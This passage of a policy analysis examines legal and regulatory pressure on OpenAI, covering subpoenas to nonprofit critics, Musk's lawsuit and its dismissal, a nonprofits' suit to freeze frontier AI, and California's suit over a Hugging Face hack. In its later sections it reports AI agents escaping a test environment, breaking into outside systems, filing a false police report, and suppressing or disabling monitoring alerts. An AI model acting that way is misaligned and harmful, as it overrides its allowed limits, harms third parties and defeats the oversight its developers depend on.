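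Parts of the rebuttal were unfair. OpenAI criticized the petitioners for saying that it meant to end the nonprofit's control, even though that was its public plan when they wrote. It also quoted the former employees' amicus brief, which called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", to support its claim that the structure protected the mission well. The former employees had written the brief to stop OpenAI from abandoning that structure.

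OpenAI also told Bonta in the letter that the nonprofit would be able to remove the business's directors "at any time, for any reason". "Not for Private Gain" had asked for this power three days earlier, though OpenAI had probably decided on it before then. Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's members, welcomed it but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

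In counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying "to take down OpenAI" while he built a competitor. From August, it used subpoenas to seek evidence that nonprofits were helping him. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and the parties to an American lawsuit can use one to get evidence from people outside the case.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) is the fullest account of OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. On August 19, a process server knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, but he was away. OpenAI's lawyers then emailed two 15-page subpoenas, one for the organization and one for Johnston. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was having dinner when a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena.

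| Recipient | What OpenAI wanted, as recipients or reporters described it |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Every funder, with dates and amounts; all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure |
| Encode | Any involvement by Musk; all documents about SB 53, California's AI safety law, and its possible effect on OpenAI |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents about SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the conversion |
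| San Francisco Foundation | Any relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Meta; everything it held about OpenAI's structure |

The other known recipients were the campaign group Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Johnston later said that OpenAI had also asked about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

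Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas on X. He said Encode had opposed OpenAI's restructuring in an amicus brief filed in Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had ties to competitors. The other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, he said, and Musk could in theory be backing them. Kwon added that using a sheriff's deputy to serve subpoenas was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

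OpenAI could reasonably ask Encode whether Musk was paying for its work, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It had less reason to ask groups whose only connection with Musk was that they disliked the same plan. Concern about Musk's funding hardly explains the request about SB 53, which has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke its promises to him. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested changes to "harmonize" it with other rules. Calvin wondered what OpenAI might gain from learning how Encode had lobbied for the bill.

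The breadth of the requests suggests that OpenAI was interested in the groups' own campaigns as well as in Musk. It doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, because lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get and then negotiate. The timing is consistent with both interests, since OpenAI was preparing for trial while also negotiating the terms of its restructuring with two attorneys general whom some of these groups were lobbying.

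In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (pretrial evidence gathering) that the company was attempting. OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). On August 29, a magistrate judge postponed further discovery about the bid and any part Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Neither decision settled whether a nonprofit had to comply with a subpoena it received, and OpenAI served one on the Future of Life Institute five weeks later.

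### What the subpoenas cost

Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin calling the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require expensive searches and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost just as much. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

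Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything, and he had avoided doing so as of October 2025, when Field was writing. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Being uninsured may be a bigger problem than the subpoena for a small group that publishes accusations against a very rich company, because one lawsuit could close the group.

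The subpoenas could also have exposed the critics' sources. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the Midas Project held private information about people who had signed its August open letter. Future sources might stay silent for fear that OpenAI will learn their names, and there is no way to count how many do.

The known recipients of the subpoenas kept speaking out. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety policy four months after Field's article appeared, and the San Francisco Foundation kept pressing for independent oversight of the charity's assets. The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought the subpoenas were distracting reporters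 from the restructuring.

### Who pays for the campaigns

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. It is fair to ask about such conflicts, because a rival could pay a charity to make its case, and readers would trust the charity more than the rival.

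The Midas Project seems unlikely to have been funded by Musk. Johnston said its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, and he denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money. Kwon thought it suspicious that the group had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old, which would mean it started around March 2024, close to Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon was roughly right about the date, but the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman a few months earlier had given many people a reason to start watching OpenAI.

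"Not for Private Gain" told Obsolete that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors, including Musk, and that none of its signatories worked for a competitor. Bell said that the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. These are the groups' own statements, but they are specific, and a false one would have helped OpenAI's lawyers.

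The Future of Life Institute does have a documented link to Musk, who gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. He helped found OpenAI that same year, so the gift is weak evidence of who paid for criticism of the company a decade later.

Rivals campaigned against the restructuring in their own names. Meta wrote to Bonta, and Musk sued OpenAI and made a bid for it. OpenAI said in a court filing that Musk had tried to recruit Zuckerberg for the bid, but that Zuckerberg did not join (Varghese, 2026, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Asks State AGs to Probe Musk's 'Anti-Competitive Behavior'*). This is evidence of contact between two rivals, but it does not involve the nonprofits.

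On April 6, 2026, weeks before Musk's case went to trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. He cited a New Yorker article published that day, which reported that Musk had hired investigators to collect damaging information about Altman. Kwon also argued that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the charity and could cripple it.

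Kwon appealed to the two officials' own interests by telling them that Musk's filings implied they "did not thoroughly investigate" the restructuring. NDTV Profit reports that he also warned that the lawsuit could undermine their October agreements with OpenAI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Russell that Musk's conduct threatened money meant for the public good. The California coalition had used much the same principle against OpenAI a year earlier. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter, and neither state has publicly announced an investigation of Musk in response.

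Even if Musk had paid for every petition, OpenAI would still have had to answer their arguments. A group's funding matters most when readers have to take its word for something, such as what an unnamed former employee said. It matters much less when readers can check the claim, as they can with "Not for Private Gain," which relied on OpenAI's published charitable purpose and Delaware case law. The benefit to a rival also proves little, since anything that slows OpenAI helps its competitors, regardless of who asks for it.

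Bonta's office refused to join Musk's lawsuit but still negotiated with OpenAI over nonprofit control, one of the issues Musk had raised.

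## What private lawsuits achieved

Elon Musk pursued his case against OpenAI without the state's help and lost in May 2026, more than two years after he first sued. By then, OpenAI's leaders had testified under oath about matters that campaigners had struggled to investigate. Six months later, four nonprofits brought a more ambitious case, asking a California judge to stop five AI developers from building more capable models.

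### What Musk claimed and wanted

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June, sued again in federal court on August 5, and added Microsoft as a defendant in November.

Elon Musk's main claim against OpenAI was breach of charitable trust. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he argued that its founders took the money on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. He also accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of unjust enrichment, arguing that they had profited at the charity's expense and should give up the gains. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

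OpenAI and Altman replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They said he had sued because he could not have sole control of the company. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and that his co-founders refused. These proposals make him a less credible witness to a promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, but OpenAI could have broken such a promise even if Musk had once wanted to break it himself.

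Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. He also sought a payment, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, put at $150 billion. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had warned that the money would come from OpenAI's charity, but AP reports that by the time of the trial Musk wanted it to go to the charity. The charity owned about a quarter of the business, so it would have borne part of the cost as a shareholder, but it would have received the whole payment. It could still have lost overall if the payment had severely damaged the business.

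The remedies Musk sought went further than anything the attorneys general obtained. The attorneys general had accepted a public benefit corporation (PBC) without caps on investors' profits, and Musk wanted to undo that arrangement.

### The injunction that Musk did not get

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting before the trial. A plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win and that he would suffer harm that money can't repair without the order. District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in March 2025, finding that Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but offered him an early trial.

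The court's refusal to grant Musk an injunction was probably the most important ruling in the case for OpenAI's governance. That same month, OpenAI accepted SoftBank's funding, which depended partly on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year. An injunction lasting until then would have let Musk make OpenAI miss its deadline, as the attorneys general could. Without one, he could only threaten to undo the restructuring later. The trial began in late April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its recapitalization.

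### Why Musk lost

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Its nine jurors served only as advisers, because federal judges decide whether to grant remedies such as removing a director or unwinding a company. A judge can ask a jury for its view of the facts but is free to reject it.

On May 18, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding as the court's own and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

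A statute of limitations sets how long someone can wait before suing. The American Bazaar lists the cutoffs for Musk's three claims as August 5, 2021; August 5, 2022; and November 14, 2021, respectively. The first date is exactly three years before Musk filed his federal suit. He could not recover for harm that occurred before a claim's cutoff. OpenAI could point to events before all three dates, including the creation of its for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

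Musk complained that he had lost on a technicality. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. Timing did decide the case, because the jurors found that he had sued too late. The time limit has a practical purpose, since staff and investors plan around a company's structure, and undoing that structure becomes more disruptive each year.

Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. That would have required deciding whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the later restructuring had violated it, and whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* notes that the jury considered none of the merits. OpenAI therefore can't cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promises. The verdict also doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not parties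 to the case.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". He would have difficulty winning because the timing of the harm was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. In the summer of 2026, an International Business Times article still described this appeal as one Musk had vowed to file. The Ninth Circuit appeal in the article's headline is in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.

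### What the trial put on the public record

Discovery lets each side demand documents and sworn answers before a trial. Much of this material stays private, but what lawyers use in court usually becomes public. Musk's trial produced hundreds of pieces of evidence. Its witnesses included Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

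Campaigners couldn't have obtained most of this themselves. They can ask a company's chair in an open letter whether the charity really supervises the business, but he doesn't have to reply.

| Subject | What came out | Its use to campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever described fears that OpenAI would collapse after Altman's firing | Shows why a legal right to fire the chief executive failed in practice |
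| Independence of the board | Bret Taylor, the chair, called the OpenAI Foundation a "grantmaking organization" | Supports the complaint that the Foundation has too few people overseeing the business |
| Safety oversight | Zico Kolter said his committee had formally requested delays to two models | Gives them a specific claim to check, though it favors OpenAI |
| Outside holdings | Documents showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier | Basis for the self-dealing charge in the OpenAI Report Card |
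| Executives' stakes | Brockman said his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion | Shows how much one executive stood to gain from the business |

Brockman's stake was about 3.5% of a company valued at $852 billion. A stake that large makes it harder to rely on executives to put a charity's purpose ahead of their own financial gain, which is why campaigners wanted directors with no financial interest in the outcome. It doesn't prove that Brockman acted improperly, since early employees of successful startups often become very rich.

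This evidence is more reliable than most of what campaigners had before, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and opposing lawyers can challenge them immediately. Kolter and Taylor still had reasons to describe OpenAI favorably, and Musk's lawyers to emphasize whatever made Altman look bad. The parties also asked only about what mattered to their own cases. For example, the trial did not lead OpenAI to publish the board resolution defining the safety committee's authority, although that resolution probably matters more to future oversight than anything Altman told Musk in 2015.

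Campaigners began using the case long before the trial. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen cited Musk's first complaint in his March 2024 letter. According to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, one of the claims he highlighted was that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. The word "evidence" overstates what a complaint offers, since it contains only one side's allegations. But the complaint gave Weissman an insider's account when OpenAI's critics had little else.

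The trial record is probably less useful to officials than to campaigners. Attorneys general can demand documents from a charity, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so both could get the same material without waiting for a trial. Still, a published transcript saves them work, and an official who ignores it can't claim the facts were unavailable.

### Whether Musk helped the campaign for nonprofit control

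The main argument that Musk helped campaigners is that his lawsuit gave them information. Public Citizen used material from his complaint in 2024, and the trial gave campaigners sworn testimony in 2026. His bid for the charity's assets and the prospect of a trial also put some pressure on OpenAI in 2025.

Winning may never have been Musk's main aim. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". If Musk wanted to embarrass a competitor, he got much of what he wanted from three weeks of testimony, whatever the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, described the case more harshly, as an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

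That description is also the basis for the opposite view, that Musk harmed the campaign. OpenAI could present almost any critic as his ally, as it did in answering the California coalition's petition, and it used discovery in his case to subpoena nonprofits. He also gave California officials a reason to keep their distance, because they worried that he wanted the charity's assets for himself.

The subpoenas mostly harmed the groups that received them. There is little sign that they changed the decisions of the attorneys general, who had received arguments for nonprofit control from people with no connection to Musk. OpenAI's attempt to link its critics to Musk would have mattered more if the officials had depended on those critics for facts they could not check.

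Musk's suit probably contributed a little to the May 2025 reversal and considerably more to the evidence available after May 2026. By then, however, OpenAI had closed its deal and made most of the concessions it was going to make.

### The nonprofits' case against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco Superior Court. They were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They named as defendants seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, including the OpenAI Foundation. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

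The California nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

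The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It works partly by borrowing, since a plaintiff can use it to challenge a practice that some other law already forbids. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
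2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community's health or property. They invoke state policies on the safe development of AI and on protecting computers from unauthorized access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

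The plaintiffs' case on hacking looks the strongest. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and they describe other incidents, including unauthorized access to government databases and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. If a judge agreed, the companies could not avoid responsibility just because nobody told the agents to attack.

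It is much harder to argue that building a more capable model is itself unlawful. The plaintiffs rely heavily on what executives have said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and in 2015 Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". These statements make it difficult for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they are forecasts and don't show that anyone has broken a law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which suggests that legislators expected them to keep building advanced models.

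Platkin's summary goes too far in calling it "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect". The remark comes from the plaintiffs' statement, which Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprints. Carmakers and drug companies routinely release products they know carry some danger, within rules about how much is acceptable and what they must tell customers. The plaintiffs' better point is that AI developers have hardly any such rules.

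A freeze on development would also be hard to justify. A judge who found that careless testing had led to hacking could order safer tests instead, so the plaintiffs would have to show that nothing milder than a freeze would protect the public. The judge would need a way to decide which models are "more capable", which is hard because a new model may be better than the old one only at programming.

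Executives often say they can't slow down alone because a competitor would overtake them. A court-ordered freeze covering all five competitors would weaken that excuse, but it would not cover developers outside the case, including those in China.

### Whether the nonprofits can sue at all

A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address potential harms from AI, and EconoTimes names Irreplaceable as one that did so.

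California's courts have been fairly open to this argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that a doctors' association had suffered a loss by spending staff time opposing an insurer's policy. But the court required the organization to have had a genuine mission before the dispute and to have spent the resources on something other than the lawsuit. Public Citizen had been writing to officials about OpenAI since January 2024, so it can probably point to earlier work. A group that exists mainly to oppose advanced AI may find it harder to identify other work that the companies diverted it from.

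This kind of lawsuit suits groups with no connection to the companies. Musk could claim that he gave OpenAI $38 million because of a promise, which almost none of its other critics can claim. The nonprofits don't need to show that a promise was broken, because they accuse the companies of harming the public. The disadvantage is that their case would not change how the companies are governed. The companies would have an enforceable duty to obey a freeze, but the same people would still appoint the directors, and the directors would weigh the same interests.

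By mid-November, no company had filed a response and no judge had issued a ruling. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

### How much leverage a lawsuit gives

Lawsuits are slow compared with corporate deals. OpenAI completed its restructuring during the almost 27 months between Musk's first complaint and a verdict. The main way to stop a deal in the meantime is an injunction, but judges grant one before trial only if the plaintiff's case already looks strong. The nonprofits will have to meet the same standard if they ask for one.

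The cost also limits who can sue. Musk could pay for years of litigation against several defendants. The nonprofits can't win damages under the law they chose, so they will need donors, lawyers willing to wait for payment, or an award of legal fees. They have also exposed themselves to discovery. OpenAI's lawyers sent long demands to nonprofits that weren't parties to Musk's case, and defendants can generally demand more from those who sue them.

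A pending case might still give critics leverage by frightening investors, but they don't seem to have been very frightened so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in March 2026, weeks before a trial in which Musk wanted to dismantle its structure. The case may have affected when OpenAI would sell shares to the public, since Goldman wrote that the verdict could clear the way for that sale.

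Within two days of the nonprofits' suit, Anthropic set terms for its own share offering at $70 to $78 a share. The shares opened on the Nasdaq the following week at $111.50, 43% above the top of that range. They might have opened higher without the suit, but investors evidently did not expect a judge to halt the company's work soon. They may have thought that both Musk and the nonprofits would lose. Most legal analysts considered Musk's case weak, so the fact that it didn't scare investors is weak evidence of how they would react to a stronger one.

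The share offering also gave the plaintiffs something to quote. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Athrappully reports that two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told the commission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have to be candid in these filings because shareholders can sue if they hide a risk, and anyone can read them. As AI developers go public, more such filings will appear, and no one will have to win a motion to get them.

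Not all private plaintiffs want AI developers to be more cautious. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that theory succeeded, companies could be held liable for voluntarily coordinating a slowdown. They would then have a reason to wait for a government or court to order the slowdown that some of their executives say they want.

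## What regulators achieved by investigation and enforcement

Unlike a private plaintiff, a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything, has lawyers on staff, and can issue subpoenas before deciding whether to sue. On November 16, 2026, four days after the nonprofits filed their case against five AI developers, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same consumer law. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

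### California's two claims

The case grew out of the July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The state's claims about OpenAI's conduct are still allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on them.

One claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already got out. The claim also covers the agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

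The accusation of misleading the public may be the easier one to prove, because a judge can compare OpenAI's promises with its records of what it did. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. By OpenAI's own account, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test by June 27 and let the work continue, which helps the state's case somewhat.

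The state also complains that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments. This is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it sounds, because researchers can't learn how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But removing the protections makes it much more important to contain the test, and OpenAI's containment failed.

The other claim is public nuisance, or harm to the community. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

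A nuisance claim lets the state ask for abatement, an order to remove the danger. OpenAI can reply that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, leaving less danger to remove. But Bonta cites OpenAI's own report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

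### Why the charity is a defendant

Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. In the introduction to his complaint, he refers to them together as "OpenAI" and makes no separate accusation against the Foundation. Including the Foundation makes practical sense because it appoints the directors of the business, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. An order against the business alone would not bind the people with the most authority over safety. But lawyers may also simply name every entity at the top of a company. The Florida Attorney General named the Foundation too, in a suit about harm to ChatGPT's users that had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

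Although Bonta is suing a charity, he introduces the case as a use of powers he has over any company doing business in California. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Its introduction alleges misleading statements and unsafe testing, and doesn't mention the company's charitable purpose or the state's 2025 MOU with OpenAI. Charity law could still come into the case, because breaches of other laws can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

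When the California Attorney General accepted OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, he announced that he had won concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, he accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, but he did not invoke the agreement that was supposed to prevent it.

The most likely explanation is that the MOU would be harder to use. Its main safety rule limits what directors may consider, so Bonta would need evidence of what they considered. The MOU also sets no fines. In a consumer case, he can start from OpenAI's public statements and what its agents did. He could also bring a similar case against a developer that has no charity for him to supervise. In September he said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI and called the work "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged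 AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

If the consumer case produces records showing that the Foundation's safety committee never heard about the early warnings, Bonta would have much better evidence in the charity case that the Foundation lacks the staff and information OpenAI promised it.

### The dispute over what OpenAI has disclosed

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all the others.

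The two numbers measure slightly different things. OpenAI's six reports cover "unexpected or concerning" behavior in general, while the 80 losses of control are the company's own count, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this difference when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Some of the 80 may have been very minor, but without descriptions of the incidents, nobody outside the company can judge how serious most of them were. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face, while the state points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

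Bonta served an investigative subpoena on September 30. His office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings while handing over very few documents. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. That is not long to collect internal records about dozens of incidents, but it was enough time to send more useful material than blog posts.

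*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's longer statement, which lists the steps the company has taken since July: publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying the affected organizations and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems. But similar accidents at competitors are not a defense against the accusation that OpenAI misled the public.

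This dispute shows a limit on officials' power. Under the MOU, OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and Bonta could also issue subpoenas, but he still depended on OpenAI to tell him how many incidents there had been. Officials can demand a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and they can't easily tell when a company has left something out.

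SB 53 did not fill the gap. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to KQED, it also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped. The rule therefore did not require OpenAI to tell the state about most of the 80.

### What a fine or a court order could do

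The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation and held both defendants responsible, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, more than two million times that amount. But according to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face and roughly 17,600 separate actions during the attack, and a court could in principle count each agent or each action instead.

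| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action during that attack | About 17,600 | $88 million |

A court could also count misleading statements, or the people who relied on them, which might produce a much larger figure. It could instead treat the whole attack as a single violation, or it could find only the business liable, which would halve every total in the table. The complaint allows for up to 100 more defendants, and each one found liable would increase the total penalty. Even $88 million would be only about 0.01% of OpenAI's value, so a fine on this scale would give the company little reason to slow its testing.

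The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those sums could be larger, but a judge would first have to work out how much OpenAI earned from testing carelessly. Tests bring in no revenue, so the state would probably have to argue that careless testing let OpenAI release products sooner.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an injunction could slow testing and delay releases, which would matter far more than a $400,000 fine to a company racing its competitors.

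An injunction would also be harder to get out of than a promise. On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the state says the pause ended on October 1. OpenAI chose when to start and end the pause, but if a judge had ordered it, the company would have had to persuade the judge that it was safe to resume.

An injunction would count as an enforceable duty on the scale of governance outcomes, because the state could take OpenAI back to court for ignoring it. It would not change who appoints the directors or require them to weigh profit differently in decisions outside the order. Bonta's suit could therefore make OpenAI's testing safer without addressing campaigners' complaints about the charity's independence.

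Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Musk's trial shows how much discovery can reveal. But most of the evidence may stay private if the parties settle before trial. OpenAI has a reason to settle because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, and so does Bonta, who could get binding safeguards sooner without waiting years for a verdict.

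Bonta also has reasons not to press too hard. California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In 2025, Bonta made keeping OpenAI in California a priority. He sued anyway, which suggests these interests don't stop the state from acting, though they could still affect what it accepts in a settlement.

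### What other officials tried

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The attorneys general asked about how ChatGPT treats its users and had announced no demand about who controls the company.

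Florida sued in June, and its Attorney General accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could influence an executive in a way that a fine on his company would not. In October eight more states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The June investigation covered similar concerns and may have led to these suits. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

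The official request closest to campaigners' concerns about governance came from ten attorneys general, led by Montana's. On May 12, 2026, they wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's plan to go public. Legal Newsline reports that they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose:

- his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, or may do so
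- deals he had proposed that would benefit those companies, and how the board reviewed them
- what the board found about his candor when it fired him in November 2023
- how OpenAI will manage his conflicts of interest after the offering

These demands are specific, and they were made before a sale that OpenAI wants to complete, when pressure should work best. But the attorneys general have no power over the commission, so their position was much like a campaign group's, except that they could point to the state pension funds that might buy the shares. OpenAI filed for its offering confidentially the following month, so the public couldn't see whether the draft answered any of the questions.

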